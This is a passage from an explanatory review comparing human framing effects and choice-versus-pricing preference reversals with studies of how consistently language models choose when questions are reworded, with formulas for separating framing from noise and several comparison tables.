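Hollard and colleagues tested whether some people are inconsistent in general by comparing each person's framing effect, repeat flips and reversals between choosing and pricing. They found no correlation among the three and concluded that no single trait makes a person prone to all of them. Their measure of the framing effect was unreliable, which weakens this evidence. People's scores in the opening and closing rounds had a correlation of only 0.36, and a measure that unreliable will seldom correlate strongly with anything else. People who flipped more on identical questions did also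 flip more between framings, in both directions, which suggests that part of the apparent response to wording is noise.

Although participants did not know that the closing round repeated the opening one, the framing gap shrank from 9 points to 4. Some may have recognised the questions or learned to convert "lose €6" into "keep €4", but participants also became more cautious in both framings, so the cause of the decline is unclear. Research on reversals between choosing and pricing has better documented how people react when someone points out an inconsistency.

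### Choosing and pricing

A person who prefers one gamble to another should also put a higher price on it. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed that people often do not. They built pairs of bets with nearly the same average value, such as these:

- a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1;
- a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2.

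The researchers expected people to look mainly at the chances when choosing and mainly at the amounts when setting a price. If so, many people would choose the bet that nearly always wins but set a higher price for the long shot. Economists and psychologists call this a preference reversal. If the bet with the higher price counts as the preferred one, the share of pairs on which the choice and the prices disagree is a reframing flip rate for a change of format.

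Lichtenstein and Slovic ran three experiments. In the largest, 173 students chose from pairs of imaginary bets and, after about an hour of other work, named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In another, 66 students went through 49 pairs and named the highest price they would pay. The last experiment was the most thorough but had only 14 participants, who played for real money on a roulette wheel. The experimenter explained at length why it was in their interest to name an honest price. They answered every question three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the final round, and only the final answers counted.

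Grether and Plott repeated the test in 1979, also with real payments. In their data, which Hollard and colleagues summarise, 91 of 273 choices conflicted with the prices. Hollard and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 41 participants and found conflicts in 107 of 245 choices.

| Experiment | All reversals | Reversals after choosing the likely bet | Reversals after choosing the long shot |
|---|---|---|---|
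| Lichtenstein and Slovic, selling prices, imaginary bets | 46% | 83% | 6% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, buying prices, imaginary bets | 40% | 51% | 27% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, selling prices, real money | 37% | 56% | 11% |
| Grether and Plott, selling prices, real money | 33% | 70% | 13% |
| Hollard and colleagues, selling prices, real money | 44% | 61% | 14% |

The reversals mostly go one way. In the largest experiment, 127 of the 173 students priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the likely bet. Random error alone would not produce such a lopsided pattern, and Lichtenstein and Slovic rejected it as the only cause. Indifference doesn't explain the reversals well either, because students who chose the likely bet rated the strength of their preference at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, whether or not their prices later contradicted the choice. The order of the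 tasks doesn't seem to matter, since Grether and Plott found similar reversal rates for choices made before and after the pricing.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but not far enough. The long shot needs much more adjustment than the likely bet, which nearly always pays. In the experiment with imaginary selling prices, students asked on average $3.56 more for the long shots than those bets were worth. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point and can compare the chances directly.

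The 49 pairs support this account. Students tended to choose the likely bet when the long shot had the larger possible loss (a correlation of 0.82 across pairs), but the losses had no such influence on their prices. Students also tended to price the long shot higher when its prize was bigger, though the size of the prize made no difference to how often they chose it.

Buying prices are a less strict test of consistency than selling prices. Someone who pays for a bet has that much less money when it is played, and under standard theory this can change which bet is worth more to them. Selling prices don't have this effect, yet reversals were more common with them. The overpricing of long shots explains this, since people ask more when selling than they offer when buying.

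After the experiment with real money, the experimenter told 11 of the 14 participants about their reversals and tried to persuade them to change their answers. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three did so only after he showed them how he could use their answers to take money from them. He would sell them the long shot at their own high price, swap it for the likely bet they preferred, buy that back at their lower price, and start again. The other two refused to change anything and insisted that their answers showed how they felt. One participant explained that he had looked at the odds when choosing and at the points when pricing, "which gave me two different perspectives on the problem."

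Most of these people gave up a reversal once they understood it, but some needed to see how it could lose them money. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes an experiment by Chu and Chu in which participants who contradicted themselves had to make the losing trades with real money. They soon stopped reversing, even on new bets. Loomes and colleagues doubt that people learn this from ordinary experience, because few meet a trader who exploits their inconsistencies within minutes. In their own experiment, participants traded repeatedly in a market where no one exploited them. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank with experience, but preference reversals did not decline.

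Gambling experience does not eliminate preference reversals either. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found them among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, including on bets that lose money on average.

Preference reversal experiments change the question more than most rewordings do, because the pricing task has people value one bet at a time without comparing the two. The results may therefore overstate how often people change their choices when a researcher only swaps the options or replaces a word. There is little within-person evidence on those smaller changes. The closest figure for gambles is the switch rate of slightly over 29% in the Berlin data, which combines the effect of the reversed display with noise and a two-week delay.

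### The rates side by side

| Kind of reframing | Measure | Rate | Did the same people answer both versions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved or lives lost (Tversky and Kahneman) | Framing gap | 50 points; flip rate between 50% and 94% | No |
| Gamble in two stages or one (Tversky and Kahneman) | Framing gap | 32 points; flip rate between 32% and 84% | No |
| Two decisions taken separately or added together (Tversky and Kahneman) | Share choosing the worse total | 73% when separate, 0% when added | No |
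| Moral outcomes described positively or negatively (*Valence framing effects on moral judgments*) | Average d | 0.50 | No |
| Amount to keep or amount to lose (Hollard and colleagues) | Framing gap | 7 points | Yes |
| No change, for comparison (Hollard and colleagues) | Repeat flip rate | About 29% | Yes |
| Display order reversed after two weeks (Kovalenko and colleagues) | Reframing flip rate | Slightly over 29% | Yes |
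| Choosing or pricing (Lichtenstein and Slovic; Grether and Plott; Hollard and colleagues) | Reframing flip rate | 33–46% | Yes |

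## How much of a framing effect is only noise?

When a framing effect is modest, most of the flips between the two framings are noise, because the same people would have changed about as many answers if they had been asked the same question twice. Economists have long argued over whether noise also explains preference reversals between choosing and pricing. The best evidence, from people who answered every question several times, suggests that noise explains only a small part of the reversals.

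### Excess flips

Suppose a respondent chooses option A with probability p under one framing and q under the other, and each answer is an independent draw. She flips between the framings if she picks A and then B, or B and then A:

reframing flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

If she answers twice under the same framing, she flips with probability 2p(1 − p) under the first and 2q(1 − q) under the second. The average of the two is

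average repeat flip rate = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the excess flips, the part that noise does not explain:

excess flips = p² − 2pq + q² = (p − q)²

For a single respondent and a single pair, the excess flip rate equals the square of the framing gap. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.7, the respondent flips between framings 34% of the time. She would flip 18% of the time on repeats of the first framing and 42% on repeats of the second. These average 30%, so 4 of the 34 percentage points are excess.

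| p | q | Reframing flip rate | Average repeat flip rate | Excess flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 42% | 42% | 0 points |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 50.5% | 49.5% | 1 point |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 34% | 30% | 4 points |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 82% | 18% | 64 points |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

Squaring makes moderate effects look small. In the example, the wording moved one person's chance of choosing A by 20 points, but this produced only four points of excess flips. Those four points do not mean that the wording matters to 4% of people, so the framing gap is worth reporting as well.

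The excess also depends on how noisy the respondent is. In the earlier example of a language model whose slight lean changes with the wording, the excess is 100 points at temperature 0 and a quarter of a point at temperature 1.

In a group, people can move in opposite directions. Suppose half the group choose A with probability 0.9 under the first framing and 0.5 under the second, and the other half do the reverse. The share choosing A is 70% both times, so the framing gap is zero. Yet everyone flips between framings 50% of the time and on repeats 34% of the time, which leaves 16 points of excess. In general,

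average excess flips = (framing gap)² + variance of the individual gaps

The excess is at least the square of the framing gap, because a variance cannot be negative. This holds even when each framing went to a different group, provided the groups were alike. The 50-point gap in the disease problem therefore implies at least 25 points of excess flips. A typical gap of 20 points implies at least 4, and the 7-point gap in the Paris experiment with amounts to keep or lose implies at least half a point. The true excess in that experiment must have been larger, because some participants moved against the trend.

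### What the subtraction requires

The researcher has to repeat both framings. In the example with p = 0.9 and q = 0.7, repeating only the first framing would give a noise rate of 18% and an apparent excess of 16 points, while repeating only the second would give 42% and minus 8 points.

The answers also have to be independent. Someone who recognises a question may repeat her earlier answer, and she is more likely to recognise an identical question than a reworded one. Her repeat flip rate will then be too low, so the wording will seem to matter even when it doesn't. Filler questions between showings reduce this problem. A language model that receives each question in a fresh conversation has no earlier answer to remember.

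The delay between the first and second answers should be the same for repeats and reframings, because people learn and change their minds over time. Measuring how much of the switching in the Berlin data came from the reversed display would have required a group who saw the same display twice.

Researchers also have to calculate the noise for each respondent and each pair before averaging, because group shares overstate it when people differ.

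Estimating p and q from a few answers and squaring the difference causes another error. A respondent who picks at random under both framings has no excess flips, but if she answers ten times under each, her two observed shares will usually differ by chance, and their squared difference will average 5 percentage points. Counting flips directly avoids this bias, though the estimated excess can be slightly negative in a small sample.

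### Converting between measures

Many studies report a majority share or the share of questions answered the same way every time, and these must be converted before they can be compared with a flip rate. The conversions below assume two options and independent answers with fixed probabilities.

If a respondent gives her more frequent answer with probability m, two of her answers agree with probability

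agreement rate = m² + (1 − m)²

A majority share of 87% therefore corresponds to an agreement rate of about 77% and a flip rate of 23%. When the 87% is an average over people, agreement can be higher. If 74% of people never changed their answer and the other 26% flipped coins, the average majority share would still be 87%, but the agreement rate would also be 87%. The contested pairs in the kidney study, with majority shares close to 87%, lie between these extremes.

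Majority shares are also too flattering when each person answers only a few times. Even a coin-flipper will usually get more of one side than the other:

| Times asked | Coin-flipper's average majority share |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 20 | 59% |

A majority share of 75% is therefore no evidence of a preference if everyone answered twice, but decent evidence if they answered twenty times. Comparing the answers two at a time avoids this problem, because a coin-flipper's answers agree in half of the comparisons on average, however many answers there are. For someone who picks A in eight of her ten answers, the formula gives 68% agreement, slightly more than the 64% from comparing her answers directly.

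Some studies of language models report how often a model gives the same answer to every variant of a question. This is a much stricter standard than agreement between two variants. Suppose a model gives the same answer to all five variants on 57% of questions. If every question is equally prone to flips, the chance m of the more common answer must satisfy m⁵ + (1 − m)⁵ = 0.57, so m is about 0.89 and any two variants agree 81% of the time. If instead the model never flips on some questions and picks at random on the rest, it must never flip on about 54% of questions, and two variants agree 77% of the time.

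The agreement rate has to be between 74% and 83%, however the flips are spread. Five answers that are not unanimous split either four to one, so 6 of the 10 pairwise comparisons agree, or three to two, so 4 do. Unanimous answers on 57% of questions correspond to a flip rate of roughly 19 to 23%, which sounds far less alarming than "inconsistent on 43% of questions". Those flips still include noise, and measuring how much requires repeating the same variant.

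### Can noise explain preference reversals?

In most preference reversals, people choose the bet they are more likely to win but put a higher price on the long shot. This asymmetry appears to show that reversals aren't noise.

An imbalance between opposite preference cycles is weaker evidence of intransitive preferences than it seems, because noise alone can produce one. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) shows this with a worked example. Imagine 100 people who each choose a likely bet over a long shot half the time. Each chooses a certain sum of money over the likely bet 93% of the time, but over the long shot only 73% of the time, because choices about the long shot are noisier. If they make all three choices, 12 or 13 of them should prefer the long shot to the money, the money to the likely bet, and the likely bet to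 the long shot, which matches the usual preference reversal. Only two or three should show the opposite cycle. A standard significance test would call this difference systematic, even though everyone's underlying preferences are transitive.

The usual way of reporting reversals exaggerates the lopsidedness further, according to Braga's *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, an earlier University of Nottingham paper. Let g be the probability that a person chooses the likely bet and h the probability that she prices it higher. The usual reversal then has probability g(1 − h) and the opposite one (1 − g)h, and the reframing flip rate is their sum. Researchers often divide the first by the share of people who chose the likely bet and the second by the share who chose the long shot, which gives 1 − h and h. If g and h are both 0.2, these rates are 80% and 20%, even though the two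 reversals are equally common and there are no excess flips.

The two kinds of reversal, each counted as a share of all answers, differ by g − h, which is the framing gap. In a well-known result, Grether and Plott reported that real payments made preference reversals more common among people who chose the likely bet. As a share of all answers, however, the usual reversal became slightly rarer.

Noise can also make g and h differ. Braga assumes that people have several complete rankings and draw one at random for each task. Suppose a person is gloomy half the time and cheerful the other half. She values the likely bet at £1 and the long shot at £2 when gloomy, and at £3 and £4 when cheerful. She never chooses the likely bet, because she values the long shot more in both moods. But a quarter of the time, she prices the likely bet while cheerful and the long shot while gloomy, which gives the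 likely bet the higher price. Therefore g is 0 and h is 0.25, even though the type of task doesn't change how she values the bets in either mood.

If any mixture of moods is possible, h can be anywhere from 12.5% to 87.5% when g is 50%, but the extremes require bizarre preferences. In simulations with more ordinary preferences and the kinds of bets researchers normally use, h and g always differed by less than 20 percentage points, and usually by less than 10.

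Braga fitted this model to seven data sets. The model easily fitted one of them, from an auction experiment, which hardly showed the usual pattern of reversals. It fitted the other six only if the gap between g and h was wider than seemed reasonable given the simulations. This counts against noise as the explanation, but not conclusively, since nobody has established which mixtures of preferences are reasonable.

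Lichtenstein and Slovic had already rejected a different model, in which people have one true preference and sometimes make mistakes. In effect, they tested only the case where half of the true preferences favour each bet. Braga let that share vary and still rejected the model for all three of Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments. In the model's best fit to the largest experiment, people picked the wrong bet 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from choosing at random.

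### When choosing is noisier than pricing

O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, are more open to noise as an explanation. They assume that each person has one true value for a lottery and that noise pushes it up or down equally often, but they allow the amount of noise to differ between choices and valuations.

Suppose a lottery is worth £10 to someone, and she can have £12 for certain instead. When she chooses between them, her answers are fairly noisy (a standard deviation of £3.80), and she takes the £12 about 70% of the time. When she is asked to value the lottery, her answers are steadier (£1.56), and she values it at less than £12 about 90% of the time. These are the probabilities from the opening example, so the formula again gives 4 points of excess flips, even though her preference is the same in both framings.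 Excess flips therefore show that the probabilities differ between two framings, but not whether the second framing changed the preference or only the amount of noise.

Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012), in *Testing the ‘standard’ model of stochastic choice under risk*, found evidence that some choices are noisier than others. They had 138 students choose between each of several bets and a series of steadily better alternatives, making each choice at least three times. The less noise there is, the more abruptly people should switch to the alternative as it improves. By this measure, choices involving the bet with a high chance of winning were less noisy than those involving the long shot when the alternatives were certain sums, but noisier when the alternatives were even longer shots. If the amount of noise depends on the comparison, a repeat flip rate from one set of questions may not apply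 to another.

If noise is symmetric and an individual's preferences are stable, p and q must fall on the same side of 50%. The same rule holds for a group's shares if preferences are also spread symmetrically around their average and unrelated to the noise. O'Donoghue and colleagues tested this rule and two looser ones on 323 experiments from earlier research and 424 experiments in which the same people made choices and gave valuations.

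| Assumptions besides stable preferences | Prediction | Earlier experiments that contradict it | Experiments with the same people that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical noise in both tasks | Equal shares | 67% | 55% |
| Symmetric preferences; symmetric noise unrelated to them | Both shares on the same side of 50% | 20% | 12% |
| Symmetric noise unrelated to preferences | A wider range of combinations | 9% | 0.5% |
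| Symmetric noise | Shares no more than 50 points apart | 3% | 0% |

The percentages count only statistically significant contradictions. On this evidence, O'Donoghue and colleagues call 80 to 90% of the experiments consistent with stable preferences. But passing such a test is weak evidence of stable preferences, because half of all possible combinations of shares satisfy the same-side rule, and more satisfy the looser rules.

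Their stricter test, which links each person's choices to that person's own valuations, gave a very different result. They sorted the 424 experiments into 84 groups that each used the same lottery, and assumed that preferences and noise both follow bell curves. Average preferences differed between choosing and valuing in 77 to 82% of the groups, depending on the estimation method. But people looked more cautious when choosing in only about half of the groups and more cautious when valuing in the rest, whereas in the classic reversal they always look more cautious when choosing. The differences might also reflect a failure of the bell-curve assumption, since the actual valuations were not symmetric around their average.

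### Asking the same people many times

Loomes and Pogrebna needed fewer assumptions because they asked every question several times. In their second experiment, 184 people chose eight times between an 80% chance of £12 and a 25% chance of £50. They also chose four times between each bet and each of a range of guaranteed amounts, and the researchers used these choices to work out the amount each person found as good as the bet. Finally, the participants valued each bet directly four times by moving a slider that always started at zero.

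When Loomes and Pogrebna took the values from the repeated choices, only 13 of the 184 people contradicted their usual choice between the bets, 12 of them in the classic direction. Their first experiment, with 101 people and a different pair of bets, gave 10 reversals. When they instead used the median of each person's four direct valuations, 118 of the 184 reversed, 117 of them in the classic direction. If reversals came from random errors in pricing, taking the median should have removed many of them.

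The choices weren't noisy enough to explain the reversals either. Of the 184 people, 144 gave the same answer all eight times. The error model needed people to choose at random, but the published counts imply a repeat flip rate of only about 9% for this choice. 85 people chose the likely bet every time while valuing the long shot at more than £12, the most that the likely bet could pay.

People who valued one long shot highly also tended to value another highly (a correlation of 0.92), but their direct valuation of a long shot correlated only weakly with the value implied by their choices (0.17). Loomes and Pogrebna conclude that pricing and choosing involve different mental processes, each fairly consistent in itself.

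Their results also fail the most lenient test in the table. People chose the likely bet 80% of the time, but only 25 of the 184, or 14%, gave it the higher direct valuation. That is a gap of 66 points, and symmetric noise around stable preferences can produce a gap of at most 50.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Loomes and Pogrebna used a pair of bets typical of preference-reversal experiments and asked people directly for a price. For their stricter test, O'Donoghue and colleagues used experiments in which people gave valuations by working down a list of choices, and most of the lotteries were of other kinds. Those valuations are closer to the repeated choices that produced few reversals for Loomes and Pogrebna. The direction of the effect also varied with the lottery: choices looked more cautious than valuations when the alternative to a certain amount had two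 possible outcomes, and less cautious when it had three. Noise cannot explain the classic reversal between a likely bet and a long shot, but that result does not extend to every other way of asking for a value.

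## How stable are language models' choices when the question changes?

Rewording a question barely changes a language model's overall ranking of the options, but its answers on individual pairs can change often. In the largest study, the same model chose differently between two versions of a dilemma 12 to 26% of the time, compared with 1 to 8% when the identical question was repeated. The largest reported effect is a framing gap of 64.5 points between two prompts that the researchers consider equivalent. None of the studies below put the same questions to people, so they cannot show whether models are less stable than people.

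### Fitting scores to a model's choices

The best-known evidence for stable preferences in models comes from Mazeika and colleagues. They asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, which ranged from "You receive a kayak" to "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that answered "A" both times counted as evenly split.

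They turned the choices into scores with a Thurstonian model, a random utility model in which each option has its own amount of noise. If options x and y have average scores μx and μy and noise variances σx² and σy², then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. A gap of one combined standard deviation gives a probability of 84%.

With 500 outcomes there are almost 125,000 possible pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them. They fitted scores to a first batch of answers, asked about pairs whose outcomes had similar scores and had rarely come up, and fitted the scores again. The final scores predicted choices on pairs left out of the fitting, more accurately for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triads formed a preference cycle.

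Mazeika and colleagues checked the effect of wording only in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, changed the capitals, punctuation and spacing, reworded the question, replaced the labels "A" and "B", and put the question after long software engineering logs. They refitted the scores for each version and correlated them with the scores from the other versions. All the correlations were high, and far above those for randomly generated scores.

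A model can beat random scores just by ranking disasters below gifts. Two sets of scores can also be highly correlated despite real differences between them. When the researchers had a model answer as Bernie Sanders and then as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.98.

The study's "citizen assembly" is Llama 3.3 70B answering as citizens whose profiles come from US census data. The study has no human participants, although people would have been a more informative comparison.

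### Why a stable ranking can hide many flips

Flips happen mostly in pairs with close scores, which affect the correlation much less than pairs that are far apart. If the scores follow a bell curve under both wordings and have a correlation of r, the share of all pairs whose order changes between the wordings is arccos(r)/π. The table gives this share, along with the share for pairs with a given gap under the first wording, measured in standard deviations of the scores.

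| Correlation | All pairs | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5% | 31% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 41% | 14% | 2% |
| 0.90 | 14% | 44% | 23% | 7% |

With a correlation of 0.95, a new wording reverses the favourite in one pair in ten overall and in four in ten of the closest pairs. The fitted scores also leave out some of the instability in the raw answers, because pooling the two orders removes order effects and basing each score on many comparisons averages out noise. Mazeika and colleagues therefore have good evidence that GPT-4o keeps roughly the same ranking when the wording changes, but this doesn't show that a particular choice would stay the same.

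*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (Jee and Shaw, 2026) cites two studies with less reassuring results. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that scores for how well a model matches a culture's values are highly unstable across formats and phrasings. Shu and colleagues (2024) found that models became less consistent when the answer options changed order or a statement was negated.

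Jee and Shaw's own experiment separates wording from noise better than the earlier correlations. They had eight models choose between pairs of films from a set of 200, given only the titles and years, at temperature 0. Each model made 4,000 comparisons in each of five runs, and the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking to every run. Critically acclaimed films that few people had seen beat blockbusters without critical acclaim in 66 to 88% of their direct comparisons, depending on the model.

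The models rarely changed an answer when asked about the same pair of films ten times. Depending on the model, between 95.9% and 100% of answers matched the model's most common answer for that pair, and three of the eight models never changed an answer. For the least consistent model, this implies a repeat flip rate (the chance that two answers to the same pair differ) of about 5 to 8%. If the films also swapped places between repeats, as they did in the main comparisons, some of those flips are order effects.

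Four of the larger models also chose between films under three wordings of the question: which film they "prefer", "like more" or find "closer to your taste". The rank correlations between wordings averaged 0.84 to 0.88, depending on the model. On the bell-curve assumption, 15 to 17% of film pairs changed order. But separate runs with the same wording had average correlations of 0.83 to 0.93 across the eight models, which implies that 12 to 18% of pairs changed order. Rewording the question seems to have changed the rankings about as much as repeating the experiment with the same wording.

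Rankings differed between runs even though the models rarely changed their answers. Each run covers at most a fifth of the 19,900 possible pairs of films, and the results of early comparisons determine which pairs come later. Much of the apparent instability therefore comes from which pairs each run happened to include.

A fourth prompt asked which film the models would recommend to a general audience. Its rankings correlated with those from the other prompts at only about 0.26 to 0.31. Since this is a different question, the change doesn't count as instability, but it shows that the method can detect a change when there is one.

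Cycles appeared in 3.8 to 12.7% of film triads, compared with 25% for coin flips and 16 to 20% in simulations based on each model's Bradley–Terry scores. Jee and Shaw conclude that the choices are more coherent than the Bradley–Terry model predicts. But this comparison favors the language models, because the simulations add fresh noise to every choice, and the language models had very little noise at temperature 0. Something else must therefore explain their cycles, such as order effects or a mixture of several rankings.

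### Do order effects show indifference?

Most researchers average a model's choices over both orders of the options, so their results depend on what an order effect means. On close pairs, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues read this as indifference, both because of the car example and because averaging over both orders made the fitted scores much better at predicting choices on new pairs.

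Averaging over both orders would also improve prediction if the models simply favoured one letter. A constant bias towards "A" would decide close pairs but have little effect on distant ones, and averaging would cancel it. The improvement therefore fits both explanations.

A question with a correct answer is a better test. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, 30 models chose between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Some prompts gave a deadline of one to five years, which only the $20,000 could meet. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, still chose the larger sum 47 to 53% of the time. Its answers depended mainly on the position of the options, and hardly at all on the size of the reward or the style of the labels, so it was not guessing at random, even though the split was nearly even.

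Indifference is a poor explanation here, because an option that arrives years too late is not as good as the other. The model may instead have failed to connect the deadline with the payment dates and chosen by position. Without a deadline, it preferred the same option even when the two swapped places. A model can therefore pass an order test on one question and fail it on a slightly harder version.

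Only leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude family, chose the payment that met the deadline 95 to 100% of the time. The smaller Claude models used a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines.

### When a new version is a new question

*Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (Lee, 2026) has the largest data set on reframing, with 366,120 forced choices by eight models at temperature 0. Most of the models are small and cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano. In one part, the models chose between pairs of ten basic values, including security, hedonism and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). In the other parts, they chose between types of evidence and between sources of information. Lee combined each pair of values with seven professional fields, three levels of severity and three deadlines, and created five versions of every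 combination.

All five versions got the same choice in 57.4 to 69.2% of cases, depending on the model. Lee also reports that at least three of the five agreed in 100% of cases, and takes this as confirmation that the models have genuine preferences. But five answers to a question with two options always include at least three that match, even if they are chosen by coin flip. The rate at which all five agreed is more informative, because five coin flips would all match only 6% of the time.

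Giving the same answer to every version of a question in 57 to 69% of cases corresponds to a flip rate of 12 to 26% between two versions. When Lee repeated some of the questions unchanged, 1.4 to 8.3% of the answers flipped, so random variation explains only part of the difference between versions. Lee says the repeats came three to four weeks later, but that cannot be true of all eight models, because two of them first took part on 9 and 10 April 2026 and the study ended on 10 April.

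The rest of the difference may be due to framing or to differences between the dilemmas themselves. Lee's prompt specifies the two values and the circumstances, but the model invents a concrete dilemma and resolves it, so the five versions are five different stories. In a hospital, a conflict between security and personal freedom could be about quarantining a traveller or about letting a frail patient go home. A person with settled views might put security first in one case and freedom in the other.

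Lee treats these changes as sensitivity to framing, although some may be reasonable responses to different situations. Lee acknowledges that there could also be a bias in the other direction, if models invent stories that make their favourite value look more justified. Outsiders cannot check either possibility because Lee's organisation does not publish the scenarios.

The models were least consistent when universalism competed with security, and most consistent when it competed with hedonism. Lee attributes the low consistency to universalism and security being adjacent in the psychological theory behind the list, though Lee's table puts them in different groups. A simpler explanation is that the models rank the two close together. Seven of the eight models have universalism and security as their top two values, while six rank hedonism last.

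### Two descriptions of one game

The 64.5-point gap comes from Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*. They asked 82 models to imagine a vote in which everybody alive must choose A or B. Anyone who chooses A survives, while those who choose B die if fewer than half of all people choose B.

One prompt describes the game in roughly those words. The other states that if more than half choose A, those who chose B will die, and that if more than half choose B, everyone will survive. Each model answered each prompt 20 times at a temperature of 0.1. The share of B answers was 4.3% with the first prompt and 68.8% with the second, counting refusals as answers other than B. Without refusals, the shares are 4.5% and 76.5%, which widens the gap to 72 points.

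A gap of 64.5 points is much larger than noise could produce. It implies at least 42 points of excess flips, even if every model moved by the same amount. The models differed widely. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the three DeepSeek models went from choosing it 25% of the time to 35%, a change that could be due to chance.

Wang and Zhang show that each combination of votes leads to the same deaths under both prompts. But the second prompt never states that people who choose A are safe if A wins. The reader has to work that out, as in the disease problem.

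The best choice also depends on what other people will do. Someone who wants as few deaths as possible has a good reason to choose B if she expects most people to choose it, and the second prompt makes that easier to expect. Her choice could therefore change with the wording even if her values didn't. The experiment shows that wording strongly affects what models do in this game, but it is weaker evidence that their preferences are unstable.

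The gap was smaller in answers with visible reasoning, where B's share rose from 0.3% to 25.4%. In answers without it, B's share rose from 5.4% to 81.1%. Wang and Zhang call this comparison exploratory, and the two sets of answers may come from models that differ in other ways.

### Improving one of the options

A model that prefers a kayak to a parrot should also prefer a better kayak to the parrot. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used this principle to test the claim by Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering*, that models have coherent values. They took 100 outcomes from that paper and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. Models compared each of the seven versions with the same 30 statements, ten times in each order at temperature 0.

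A model passes the test for an outcome paired with a fixed statement if improving the outcome never makes the model less likely to choose it. Across 16 models and settings, the pass rate ranged from 10.1% to 80.1% and averaged 59.5%. The models could mostly tell which versions of an outcome were better, since they chose the better one 90.8% to 99.4% of the time when they compared two versions directly. In the failed cases, their choices were often intransitive. For example, they preferred a better kayak to an ordinary one and the ordinary kayak to a parrot, but the parrot to the better kayak.

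The test is strict because a single dip at any of the six steps counts as a failure. If the steps were independent, dips on about 8% of them would produce the average pass rate. A curve that never falls also fits the models' choices well, explaining 93% of the variation on average.

In another way, the test is too easy, because a model can pass without ever changing its choice. A model that chooses the parrot over all seven kayaks passes because its choices never show a dip. Those choices can be coherent, but they show only that the model values the two options very differently. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but its choices showed a reliable upward trend in only 58% of cases, the lowest share of all.

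The same problem affects the finding that reasoning makes models more coherent. Letting GPT-5.4 Mini reason raised its pass rate from 54.1% to 74.3%, but the share of cases with a reliable upward trend fell from 82.3% to 70.0%. Reasoning also raised the pass rates of the other two GPT-5.4 models but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

Larger models weren't always more coherent in these results. Without reasoning, the full GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of the time, less often than the smaller Mini version. By topic, pass rates were lowest for outcomes about religion and personal freedom and highest for those about life and species.

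### Prices that no single set of values fits

Asking for prices instead of choices shows how large an inconsistency is as well as whether one exists. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a traveller's or tenant's preferences and asked how much that person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. In separate prompts, they showed the models two priced offers and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the offers equally attractive.

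Suppose a model answers that the user would pay $300 for room X, listed at $200, and $350 for room Y, listed at $280. X is worth $100 more than its price and Y only $70 more, so Y would have to cost $30 less to match X. If the model sees both offers together and answers that Y could cost $20 more and still match X, the direct comparison favours Y, while the separate valuations favour X.

The researchers asked each model every question 15 times, which let them separate lasting contradictions from noise. None of the six models' average answers fitted a single set of dollar values. The typical error was 1.6 to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and 18.9 to 44.9% for hotel rooms. The two methods gave significantly different results in 42 to 88% of comparisons, but reliably favoured opposite offers in only 2.1 to 12.5% (one to six of the 48 comparisons per model).

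A model can also have few significant contradictions because its answers are noisy. Qwen 3.6 27B had the largest average error on hotel rooms, $247, but the fewest significant contradictions between the two methods. Its answers probably varied more from one call to the next, which makes contradictions harder to detect.

These reversals resemble the conflicts between choosing and pricing in people, where 33 to 46% of preferences reversed, but the rates are not comparable. The human experiments used bets designed to provoke reversals and counted every reversal, including those caused by noise. Also, the models were estimating what somebody else would pay. Ford and colleagues suggest giving their questions to both people and models.

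### The measurements side by side

The GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models in these studies are from 2024, so the main evidence for stability under rewording comes from models about two years old. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano are from 2025. The newest models studied, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, are from 2026 but already have successors.

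| Study | Models | What changed | Measure | Result | Temperature | Repeat noise measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
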